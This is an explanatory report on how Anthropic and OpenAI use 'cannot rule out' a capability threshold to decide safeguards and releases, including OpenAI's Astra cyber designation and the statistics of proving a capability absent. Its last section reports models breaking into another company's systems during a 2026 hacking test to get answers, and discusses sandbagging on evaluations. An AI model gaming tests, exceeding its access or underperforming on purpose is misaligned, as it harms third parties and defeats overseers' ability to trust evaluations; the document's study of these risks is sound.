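# "Cannot rule out" as a release decision rule in frontier AI model documentation

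## Capability thresholds and what it means that a test cannot exclude one

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, publish policies that name certain levels of dangerous ability in advance and promise stronger protections for any model that reaches them. Since May 2025, both companies have applied such protections to models without claiming that the models had reached those levels. They said their tests could no longer show that the models had not. The companies usually say they "cannot rule out" the level, and this phrase now works as a decision rule because it determines the conditions under which they release a model.

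On 7 August 2026, after several days of internal tests and input from experts, OpenAI said of Astra, a model it had not yet released, that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities under our Preparedness Framework" (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Under the framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

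That statement committed OpenAI only on how it would handle Astra before general release. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, began monitoring every use in which the model acts through tools, and said it would bring in government agencies and outside safety organisations to test it. OpenAI did not assert that Astra could do these things, and it called the results preliminary. It also did not promise to withhold the model. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was working to make Astra generally available.

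The word "commit" also needs some caution, because these policies are voluntary. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that the framework, despite its many procedures, does not oblige OpenAI to carry out any particular protective practice. Whether or not one fully accepts their argument, outsiders can hold a developer only to what it wrote, so the exact wording matters.

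### The vocabulary

A *framework* is a developer's published policy linking dangerous abilities to protections. OpenAI first published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023. The second version (2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

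A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability that a framework defines in advance, usually by what somebody could do with the model's help. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology, for example, if it can give meaningful help to a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI describes High as ability that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical, the level above it, as ability that could open unprecedented new ones. Anthropic uses its own labels for much the same idea. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines CBRN-3 as the ability to significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

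A *safeguard standard* is the set of protections tied to a capability threshold. Under its baseline standard, AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), Anthropic trains models to refuse dangerous weapons requests and defends their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against opportunistic thieves. The ASL-3 Standard adds more than 100 security controls and classifiers, which are programs that screen users' inputs and the model's outputs and block a narrow class of weapons-related text. One of the security controls limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so a thief would need a long time to copy them and would be more likely to be detected. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, but it still commits to at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

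Developers report their tests and safety decisions in a *system card*, which they publish with the model. OpenAI's update *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) gave a few results and left the details of the company's safety, security and alignment testing to the system card it would publish at launch.

Developers cannot directly test whether a model helps people build a biological weapon, because the test would itself be a crime. They therefore use *proxy tests*, safe tasks whose results stand in for the dangerous ability. OpenAI's biological tests, for instance, include questions on troubleshooting laboratory processes. For its automated tests, OpenAI also sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score at which a model may have reached the capability threshold. The capability threshold is a level of real-world ability, so a model can reach the indicative score without having that ability.

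*Uplift* is how much better people do a task with the model than without it. If 3 in 20 novices complete a laboratory procedure with ordinary search tools, and 9 in 20 complete it when they also have the model, the uplift is 6 more successes in 20. The result depends on which tools the people without the model have. OpenAI measures its High threshold in biology against the tools available in 2021. A comparison with the tools of 2026, many of which contain AI, would probably show less uplift for the same model.

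*Elicitation* is testers' effort to bring out everything a model can do. If a model has learned to decline questions about pathogens, a low score on them may reflect its refusals rather than what it knows. OpenAI therefore tests versions that almost never refuse on safety grounds, at the highest settings and with the best supporting software it has. It still regards the result of any single effort as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model may do in real use.

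### Three answers and two actions

Testing a model against a capability threshold can have three outcomes. It can exclude, or "rule out", the threshold by showing that the model is below it. It can confirm the threshold by showing that the model is at or above it. Or the evidence can support neither conclusion, which leaves the question unresolved.

Suppose a dangerous ability is measured on a single scale with a threshold at T, and the developer is confident from testing that the model's ability lies between a low value L and a high value U.

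- If U < T, the developer has excluded the threshold.
- If L ≥ T, it has confirmed the threshold.
- If L < T ≤ U, the question is unresolved.

Real abilities do not line up on one scale, and developers seldom publish anything like U, but the picture helps explain why excluding a threshold is hard. Elicitation supplies L, because a model that solved a task can solve at least that task. U has to come from an argument about what better testers, or next year's supporting software, could get out of the same model. If OpenAI is right to call its measurements a lower bound, no score, however low, can exclude a threshold by itself. Excluding one also requires a judgement about how far the true ability could lie above the score.

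A developer can usually either keep its ordinary safeguards or apply the stricter standard that belongs to the threshold. A model shown to be below the threshold gets the ordinary safeguards, and a model shown to have reached it gets the stricter ones. The dispute is only over models that have not been shown to be on either side. The "cannot rule out" rule gives these models the stricter safeguards. In terms of the picture, the developer applies them unless U < T. Under the opposite rule, a developer would keep the ordinary safeguards until L ≥ T.

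Anthropic's 2025 policy stated the rule in almost those terms. If the company could not show, as required, that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed" it. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews test results, can find that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that the group needs deeper research. A "cannot rule out" rule specifies how the company should handle the model during that research, which the third finding leaves open.

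Unresolved cases are not rare or brief. Reviewing its first years with such a policy, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick, easy tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to support a strong argument that the risk was high. Anthropic had also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. The doubt came as much from the limits of the tests as from the models, and a developer with harder and quicker tests might have been able to place the same models above or below the threshold.

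A *designation* is a developer's decision to handle a model as being at a threshold. It is *provisional* if the developer's only reason is that it could not exclude the threshold. The standard example is Claude Opus 4, the first model that Anthropic released above ASL-2. Anthropic launched it under ASL-3 in May 2025 and wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model's capabilities required those protections, but that it had ruled out the need for anything stronger. A developer can thus exclude one threshold for a model while leaving a lower one unresolved, so a statement that a company "cannot rule out" dangerous ability means little unless the reader knows which threshold it concerns.

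### Four phrases that are easy to confuse

Developers and journalists describe these situations in four ways that sound alike.

When a company writes that a model has "reached", "meets" or has "crossed" a capability threshold, it is claiming that the model has the ability and that the company has evidence of it. OpenAI wrote on 1 September 2026 that Astra "meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". A reader can ask for the evidence and dispute it.

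"Treated as" describes what the company does. In the same update, OpenAI mentioned the first model it had "treated as High capability in cybersecurity", which it had deployed that February. The phrase could follow either a confirmed finding or an unresolved one, so the reader learns about the safeguards but not the reason for them. "Assessed at" is similarly ambiguous. In its August post, OpenAI said it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High threshold rather than the Critical one. This makes clear that OpenAI did not place them at Critical, but not whether it had confirmed High for each of them or had only been unable to exclude it.

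"Cannot rule out" means that the company has looked and does not have the evidence to show that the model is below the threshold. Strictly, it carries no estimate of how likely the ability is. A developer that thinks the chance is one in twenty and a developer that thinks it is nine in ten could both write the sentence honestly. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) uses "may have" for the same state of knowledge. It reports that OpenAI "determined" on 7 August that Astra may have critical cyber capabilities. A hurried reader could easily take "determined" to mean that OpenAI had found these capabilities, when it had determined only that they were possible.

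"Approaching" describes how close a model is to a threshold. OpenAI says that its models "approached" its High threshold for biology in June 2025, and that it then set out how it would strengthen its safeguards. A company can say this even when it is sure that its models are still below the threshold. Being close is a reason to start building safeguards, while being unable to exclude the threshold is, under the rule, a reason to have them in place before release. Neither implies the other. In a footnote to its 2025 policy, Anthropic foresaw long periods in which models would be "not demonstrably close" to a threshold but it would still be unable to rule out the risk. OpenAI blurred the difference in its August post, where it recalled the approach to High in biology and said it was "applying the same principle here", although it had just made a different kind of statement about the model in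 question.

Press reports can quickly blur the difference between being unable to rule out a capability and finding it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) kept the word "potential" in its headline. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) called the "cannot rule out" statement "a designation". The word is defensible if it means a provisional designation, since OpenAI had by then changed how it handled the model. But OpenAI reserved the term for its September finding, more than three weeks after the August report, when it called Astra the first model it was "designating" at Critical. Anyone who took the August report to mean that OpenAI had already found Critical ability was mistaken.

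### Release under conditions

None of this forbids a release. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy a model could go out by either of two routes. The company could show that the model was far enough below the threshold for ASL-2 to suffice, or it could put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and confirm that the model was far enough from the next threshold up. An unresolved model loses the first route and keeps the second. If Anthropic could not apply the safeguards at once, it would use interim measures, and only if those failed would it withdraw the model or delete its weights. (That text is no longer in force: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026.)

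OpenAI's framework works in a similar way at High, where safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment. At Critical, the duties begin during development, and the choice of phrase can have a large effect. The 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model at Critical until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It separately requires additional safeguards for models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical. On a literal reading, "reached" would have triggered the halt on 7 August, while "cannot rule out" allowed OpenAI to pause some of the work on Astra and continue the rest under tighter controls. This does not show that OpenAI chose the words for this reason, but it is a good reason to check which duty a given phrase triggers.

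A company can still release a model that it has confirmed reaches a threshold. OpenAI declared Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release in the same update, though it at first limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers. On 5 November 2026 it gave a few vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which it had also rated Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. That model is for finding software vulnerabilities and testing how attackers could use them. OpenAI also holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, names GPT-6.1 Astra as an example.

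## Finding the default rule in a developer's safety framework

A framework's default rule is in the few sentences that state what the company does when its tests of a model are inconclusive. The main question is who has to prove what, because that determines whether inconclusive tests lead to stricter safeguards or change nothing. Some frameworks have no such sentence, which leaves the decision to the people in charge at the time.

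Companies seldom give this rule its own heading. Parts of it may appear in the section on test results, a footnote, the glossary or the conditions for release. For each framework, it helps to note what triggers the rule, who bears the burden of proof, who decides, what follows from the decision and how the company could reverse it.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good starting point because it is a rare example of a complete written rule. It took effect on 14 May 2025, the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic has since rewritten it.

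### What Anthropic had to show

Under section 3.2, Anthropic had to assess whether a model was unlikely to reach any capability threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Post-training enhancements are improvements made after the main training, such as better prompts, further training on a narrow task (fine-tuning), or software that lets the model use tools. Anthropic called them widely accessible if a moderately resourced group could use them without confidential information or large custom infrastructure.

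The claim therefore covered more than the model's ability when it was tested. Anthropic wanted to allow for the possibility that, in the following months, someone would steal the model or modify it through Anthropic's fine-tuning service and so bring it up to the threshold. In the same footnote, Anthropic conceded that these future effects are very hard to estimate.

To support the claim, Anthropic had to satisfy four criteria.

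A threat model describes who might cause a harm, by what route, and at which points they would need the AI model's help. Anthropic had to make a compelling case that it had mapped the most likely and consequential threat models, and to argue that none outside its tests carried substantial risk. It is hard to see what could prove the second claim, since it covers threats the company has not thought of. Outsiders could check it only in part, because Anthropic treated its list of worrying weapons-related abilities as sensitive and planned to share it only with bodies such as government AI safety institutes.

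The evaluations had to give strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. Anthropic also had to explain the results and check, at the time of testing, that they came from the model's abilities and not from a flaw in the test. If a model fails a planning task because the test software crashed, for example, the failure is not evidence of safety.

To meet the elicitation requirement, Anthropic had to show that its researchers, with enough resources to stand in for realistic attackers, could not get sufficiently useful results from the model. They had to test versions without safety training, on the assumption that attackers might steal the weights or get around the model's refusals. At a minimum, they had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible.

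Anthropic had to estimate how likely more training and better elicitation were to raise the scores before the next full round of tests. It called these estimates informal and described the underlying research questions as open. The policy set no value at which a forecast would invalidate the case.

None of the four criteria came with a number. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, included numbers, such as spending 1% of computing power on elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer. Anthropic dropped them in October 2024, explaining that the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer a model needs. In the same revision, it stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and began requiring an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. This raised the burden of proof but made it harder for outsiders to tell when the company had met it.

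Because Anthropic needed to meet all four criteria, its case could fail without a single alarming result. For example, a model might do badly on every biology test, but Anthropic would not have made its case if testers could not show that the model would still do badly after attackers had spent a few months fine-tuning it.

Anthropic allowed itself to rule out both of its thresholds on automating AI research by showing that a model could not independently complete a wide range of software tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours. A model that fails at those tasks can hardly replace a researcher. Once a model could do them, Anthropic had to test for the thresholds directly.

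### What followed if it could not

Section 3.3, which contains the instruction to "act as though" a model has crossed the threshold, allowed Anthropic only two conclusions, that it had shown the model was far enough below the threshold or that it had not. The section had no separate procedure for confirming that a model had reached a threshold, and it treated confirmed and unresolved models the same. Anthropic's glossary fits this reading, defining the ASL-3 Standard as the safeguards required when a model "cannot be certified as ASL-2 appropriate". A reader who looked only at the definition of the CBRN-3 threshold would wrongly conclude that Anthropic had to find that a model had the capability before upgrading its safeguards.

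In the main text, Anthropic "will" act as though the model has crossed the threshold. Footnote 9 covers the long periods in which a model is not demonstrably close to a threshold but the risk remains open. There, Anthropic may be unable to rule out the risk "to our satisfaction" and may "thus choose" to apply the safeguards. The footnote does not cancel the commitment, but it shows how much discretion the company kept. Anthropic judged for itself whether its case was good enough, and the policy required the safeguards only after Anthropic had found that it was not.

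The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff in charge of carrying out the policy, judged the case and decided on release. If they wanted to go ahead, they had to share their decision and the supporting report with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on policy changes, but they did not need approval from either. Anthropic would generally collect expert feedback to improve its later methods, but said only that it would "likely" do so before a high-stakes decision. The company therefore both bore the burden of proof and decided whether it had met it. The main checks on an over-optimistic judgement were that somebody had to write the argument down and that Anthropic promised to publish a summary of it on release.

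After a failed case, Anthropic could not train another model of comparable or greater ability until it had the ASL-3 security measures in place. It also had to notify the US government that a model needed more than ASL-2 protection. If the new safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could use interim measures such as blocking some answers or sending questions on certain subjects to a weaker model.

Anthropic (2024) put the same sentence into version 2.0 of the policy seven months before it released Claude Opus 4, so it did not write the rule for that model. However, version 2.2 changed the standard to which the rule leads, so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the danger at CBRN-3 came from large numbers of users getting an unguarded model, and that a widely shared method of bypassing the safeguards would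 cause this more easily than a theft would. The argument is plausible for that threshold. But a company can change what its default rule requires without changing the rule itself, so anyone comparing two releases has to check which version of the safeguards applied to each.

The rule also had gaps. Anthropic first ran a preliminary check, and a model that was not "notably more capable" than the last one to go through full testing needed no further tests, so Anthropic did not have to prove that the model was below a threshold. The rule also could not apply where Anthropic had not defined a threshold. In May 2025 it had none for cyberattacks, which it listed as an ability that needed investigation and promised to test for, before or after release. Under that text, a serious doubt about a model's hacking ability would not have triggered ASL-3 by default.

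### The next threshold up

The stricter safeguards also rest on an assumption. ASL-3 security had to protect the weights against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and untargeted state hacking, but not against state programmes that target Anthropic specifically or roughly ten other groups with state-level resources. Anthropic justified these exclusions by saying that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these groups' ability to do harm. If the testing does not confirm this, ASL-3 may be too weak for the model.

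That is why Anthropic could release a model under ASL-3 only after showing that the model was sufficiently far from the next set of thresholds. In biology, the next threshold was CBRN-4, the ability to give substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Anthropic described this as bringing a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists close to the performance of a world-class state programme. Section 5 of the policy required Anthropic to repeat the procedures of section 3 for this second case, so it had to meet the same four criteria against a higher threshold.

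We can extend the earlier picture, in which testers are confident that a model's ability lies between L and U, to cover both cases. Let T₁ be the threshold in question and T₂ the next one up.

- If U < T₁, the ordinary safeguards are enough.
- If T₁ ≤ U < T₂, the company may release the model with the stricter safeguards.
- If U ≥ T₂, even the stricter safeguards are not enough.

None of these conditions uses the lower value, L. Anthropic's rule bases a model's safeguards on an estimate of what the model might be able to do, which is less certain than what it has demonstrably done.

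Such a rule works only if the company has defined T₂ and can still show that its model is below it. In October 2024 Anthropic had only one threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It added a higher one, CBRN-4, in March 2025, shortly before it needed to exclude that level for Claude Opus 4. This was consistent with Section 5 of its policy, which required Anthropic, while upgrading its safeguards, to add any thresholds for which the new safeguards would be insufficient. In the March revision Anthropic also dropped an older commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below, explaining that thresholds do not come in neat, matching steps.

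Letting a company define a threshold at about the time it has to rule it out is a weakness, because a higher threshold is easier to rule out. Nothing in the policy suggests that Anthropic set CBRN-4 high for this reason, and helping a state programme is a natural step up from helping a science graduate. Still, a reader should compare the date and wording of the upper threshold with the date of the release that depends on it.

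Failing to exclude the upper threshold would have been far more disruptive than failing to exclude the lower one. Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4 safeguards, which it had not yet specified but had promised to describe before training or deploying any model that reached the threshold. If Anthropic could not rule out CBRN-4 for a model, it could not release the model by either of the policy's two routes. Section 6.1 set the same conditions for storing a model, and the interim measures in section 6.2 were written for a company that could not yet meet ASL-3. Read literally, the policy would not have let Anthropic even keep the model. A company in that position has a strong incentive to find that it can exclude the upper threshold.

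### OpenAI's framework leaves the choice open

OpenAI's April 2025 framework applies to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance" of reaching a threshold whose risks the company has not already addressed in an existing safeguards report. The duty to add safeguards is much narrower, since it applies only to systems that "reach" High or Critical. The framework does not specify what OpenAI must do with a model that still has a plausible chance of being at High after testing.

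OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model, and staff compile the results and any noteworthy observations into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI notes that its reports parallel Anthropic's, but Anthropic's staff had to argue that the threshold was sufficiently far away, while OpenAI's staff collect evidence for the group to weigh. If the scores stay below the indicative thresholds set in advance, the group "may conclude" that the model lacks the ability and recommend no further action. Under Anthropic's policy, low scores would have met only part of one of four criteria.

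If the results are unclear, the group can ask for "deep dives", such as laboratory studies, tests by outside organisations, or attempts by human experts to get dangerous results from the model. The framework does not say which safeguards apply in the meantime, or what happens if the deep dives are also inconclusive.

Two passages come close to a default rule. In section 4, OpenAI commits to start work on safeguards if a system "appears likely to cross" a threshold, even before a formal finding. This is weaker than Anthropic's rule in two ways. It would not cover a model with a one-in-five chance of being over the threshold, although OpenAI could not rule out that the model was over it. OpenAI also promises only to start the work, not to finish it before release. The other passage concerns sandbagging, when a model performs worse on a test than it would in real use. OpenAI lists using a "conservative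 upper bound" on the results as one possible response. That would mean basing the decision on U, as Anthropic's rule does, but OpenAI proposes it only for sandbagging and does not commit to it.

So the April 2025 text contains no written default, though OpenAI has taken the cautious course in practice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet Californian and European rules on AI, gives an example of how the company builds in safety margins. "Out of an abundance of caution", OpenAI had treated models as crossing a threshold where it was "unable to rule out that a new threshold had been reached", even without direct evidence. This describes past practice, and OpenAI could stop it without breaking a stated rule.

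The description still constrains OpenAI to some degree. In that document, OpenAI says that it incorporates "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. If it later released a model whose threshold status was unresolved under ordinary safeguards, a regulator could reasonably ask why the margin was no longer appropriate. OpenAI also says that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has. On this view, OpenAI can learn a good deal from a weak score on an easy test, but from a strong score it learns mainly that it needs a harder test.

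OpenAI's handling of Astra in August 2026 followed the approach it had taken to biology in 2025, according to Help Net Security. A reader could reasonably predict from these two cases that OpenAI would do the same in a third field, but that prediction is weaker than a commitment, especially when caution becomes expensive.

OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and leadership appoints its members and chair. Leadership can also decide without the group, and the group cannot block a release by delaying. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. On paper, this is a stronger check than the one in Anthropic's 2025 policy, under which the board received the decision but had no stated power in that procedure to overturn it.

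OpenAI also does not require proof that a model released at High is below Critical. If automated results suggest that a model may be at or near Critical, the advisory group decides whether to order deeper tests. It may well order them every time, but the framework does not require it to.

The framework's text may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching Critical. In November OpenAI described new practices, including safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. Requiring a safety case would put the burden of proof on the company, much as Anthropic's 2025 policy did. But in the November post OpenAI does not say what happens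 if a safety case is inconclusive, and its wording that determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group is looser than the framework's 2025 text.

Any framework that uses warning scores may have the same gap, including Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which uses alert thresholds. A warning score marks when a company should investigate further, but a default rule must also specify which safeguards the model gets if that investigation is inconclusive.

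### Release at the highest level

Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's framework, so once OpenAI has placed a model there, no higher threshold T₂ remains to rule out. The case for release then has to rest on the safeguards alone. OpenAI argued for releasing Astra this way in September 2026, saying that its safeguards had to stop malicious users from exploiting the model and to detect and contain harmful actions the model might take by itself. It did not say how far above the Critical threshold Astra might be, and the framework did not require it to.

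This leaves a gap in the argument, because tests showed that Astra could build working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system, which gives a value for L but none for U. At High, a company can at least try to show that a model falls short of Critical and design its safeguards accordingly, but safeguards at Critical have to hold against an ability for which nobody has given an upper limit.

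The label also stops distinguishing between models. GPT-6 Cyber has the same rating as Astra, yet OpenAI released it only to vetted customers. According to CNA, OpenAI said GPT-6 Cyber had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The restriction may be sensible, but readers can learn of it only from the terms of access, not from the rating.

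*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the 2025 text, had called the Critical threshold for cybersecurity "extremely high" and found it unclear what level of assurance would suffice for the safeguards against misuse at High. While the Critical threshold seems remote, a company can easily rule it out and has little reason to work out what it would require. Once a model reaches it, the company has to set the standard of proof for its safeguards with the model already finished or nearly finished.

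Anthropic's 2025 policy would have handled its own highest levels differently. Section 5 required the company to add higher thresholds, so it would have had to keep arguing for an upper limit, but against a threshold it was still drafting.

### The two rules side by side

Neither framework has a clause on withdrawing a designation. Anthropic's policy allows it implicitly, because the company could reassess an existing model, which would fall under ASL-2 by the terms of section 3.3 if the company made the full case for it. OpenAI's advisory group could find after further research that a model had not crossed the threshold.

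Both companies reserved the right to reduce their safeguards if a competitor goes ahead without comparable ones. Doing so would not change the designation. OpenAI attached more conditions. It must rigorously confirm that the competitor has gone ahead without comparable safeguards, judge that reducing its own does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the competitor. Anthropic committed in a footnote to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government to regulate.

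| | Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (May 2025) | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Anthropic cannot make its four-part case that the model is far enough below a threshold | The advisory group finds that the model has crossed a threshold; an unresolved result triggers no stated safeguards |
| Burden of proof | On the company, to exclude the threshold | Not assigned; the group weighs all the evidence |
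| Decider | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and Trust receive the decision | Chief executive or a delegate, on the group's advice; the board may reverse the decision |
| Consequence of an unresolved result | ASL-3 safeguards, plus proof that the model is far enough below the next threshold | Further research if the group asks for it; work on safeguards starts if a crossing appears likely |
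| Written default | Yes | No; OpenAI has described its cautious practice elsewhere |
| Provision for reversal | No explicit clause; a successful new assessment would restore ASL-2 | No explicit clause; the group could make a new finding |

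## Judging whether the tests still exclude a threshold

Anthropic's written rule and OpenAI's practice both depend on whether a developer's tests still show that a model is below a threshold. A low score on a proxy test can be good evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but a high score does not show that the model has it.

A low score on a proxy test can rule out a dangerous ability even though a high score does not establish it, because the test usually covers only one of the many skills the dangerous task requires. Suppose nobody can make a virus from its genetic sequence without working out why a batch of cells has died. A model that cannot help with that cannot guide a novice through the whole job. If the model can answer every question about dying cells, the novice still has to get the materials, keep the samples sterile and notice when something has gone wrong. *Does frontier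 AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the research non-profit Active Site of its own laboratory trial, compares good scores on biology quizzes to memorising a driver's manual, which does not predict how well someone drives.

The comparison also shows a weakness in arguments from low scores, since many experienced drivers would fail a written test on the manual. *Declare and Justify* (2024) points out that a low score excludes an ability only if success on the proxy test is necessary for success at the dangerous task. The paper considers this assumption of necessity defensible for human misuse, provided that the testers understand the threat as well as the attackers do. It is much harder to defend for AI systems that act by themselves, because they may reach the same end in ways no human would use.

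The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses the term "bottleneck assessment" in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) for a method in which experts name a skill an attacker cannot succeed without, and testers check whether the model supplies it. Companies often argued that a model was safe because it lacked a capability, without spelling the argument out. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan, a researcher at a non-profit that tests models, says that companies implicitly relied on low benchmark scores to justify safety.

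### What a run of failures shows

Before testers can say that a missing skill blocks an attacker, they have to show that the model lacks it. They only see that the model did not do something, and have to infer that it cannot.

A model that fails a task 20 times in a row may still have a true success rate, p, above zero. If the attempts are independent, the chance of 20 straight failures is (1 − p)²⁰. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. The bound is about 5% after 60 straight failures and 1% after about 300. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same bounds.

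Whether 14% is reassuring depends on how many times an attacker can try. If the true success rate were 14%, an attacker who had ten attempts at a task and could recognise a success would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. At 5% the chance would be 40%, and at 1% about 10%. Twenty test attempts without a success therefore cannot exclude the possibility that the model would be quite useful to a patient attacker.

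The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but they often share a prompt, a set of tools and a time limit, and may all fail for the same reason. If the 20 attempts were four prompts run five times each, and the repeats nearly always gave the same result, the testers would have something closer to four independent attempts, and the bound for four failures is about 53%.

Using the bound to exclude a threshold also assumes good elicitation, because the bound applies to the success rate under the testers' prompts, tools and budget. If that set-up is weak, more attempts with it cannot make up for that. Six thousand failures would lower the bound to 0.05%, but an attacker with better software might still succeed on the first day.

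*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, treats a claim of absence as a formal statistical test. Testers must first name the success rate that would be too high, then calculate how many failures would show that the model is below it. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied this test to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings rested on too few trials for the policy claims attached to them. They also offer a method that adds trials one at a time and stops when the answer is clear, which saves up to 40% of the trials on average when the capability is absent.

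They also correct for testing several abilities at once, since each extra test is another chance to clear a dangerous model by luck. With ten abilities, the simplest correction requires 99.5% confidence on each, which raises the upper bound on the success rate after 20 failures from 14% to about 23%. Anthropic's 2025 policy did not specify what success rate would be too high, so a reader could calculate such a bound but had nothing to compare it with.

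A clean record is also much weaker evidence when harmful outputs are rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares two hypotheses about how often a model produces harmful output over 520 trials, where one rate is half the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean record favours the lower one by about 14 to 1. If they are one in 10,000 and one in 20,000, it favours the lower one by only about 1.03 to 1, which is practically no evidence. But a single harmful output that testers can reproduce shows that the model can produce it, and no clean record can disprove that.

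### How exclusion fails

Faults in testing can make a model's score too high or too low. If the score is too high, a developer that follows the "cannot rule out" rule may apply safeguards the model does not need. A score that is too low is more dangerous, because the developer may release a model under ordinary safeguards when it needs stricter ones.

Saturation is the main reason biology tests no longer exclude a threshold. A test is saturated when models score so well that their results can't be used to argue that they fall below the threshold. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a researcher on Active Site's trial, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that Claude went from below world-class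 experts to comfortably above them on a virology test within a year.

A harder test can restore some room between models' scores and the maximum. *LABBench2* (2026), a successor to a widely used set of biology research tasks, requires open answers and makes models find or read files. Models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on it than on matching parts of the original. The models had not become less able, so their lower scores are not evidence that they are safer. Anyone using the new test has to justify again which score would exclude a threshold. The new test may also not stay hard for long, since most biology benchmarks seem to last only months before models beat them, according to METR. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, has asked for tests that resist saturation and can also rule in serious risks.

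Training contamination occurs when a model sees a test's questions or answers during training. It inflates the score, which can prevent a developer from excluding a threshold that the model is below. A low score despite contamination is still informative. The Frontier Model Forum lists removing contaminated material among the practices that make comparisons between models accurate. Models can also obtain answers during a test. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recounts OpenAI's report that, in 2026, models in a hacking test broke into another company's systems to get the solutions. A good score obtained that way would not show that a model could solve the tasks, although the break-in is evidence of hacking ability.

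Weak elicitation makes the score too low. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that current evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capabilities at all. One reason to take this argument seriously is that outside developers may need months to build the tools that make a new model most useful, as METR notes, while companies have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

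A model that recognises a test could also score low on purpose, which is called sandbagging. The Frontier Model Forum warned in April 2025 that developers may increasingly have to consider abilities that undermine assessments, and OpenAI's framework from the same month included a provision for sandbagging. The 2026 break-in is related evidence because the models pursued the test's answers instead of working on its tasks, but it was not sandbagging, since they were trying to raise their scores. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, wants developers who argue that a model is incapable to include evidence that they guarded against both sandbagging and ordinary under-elicitation.

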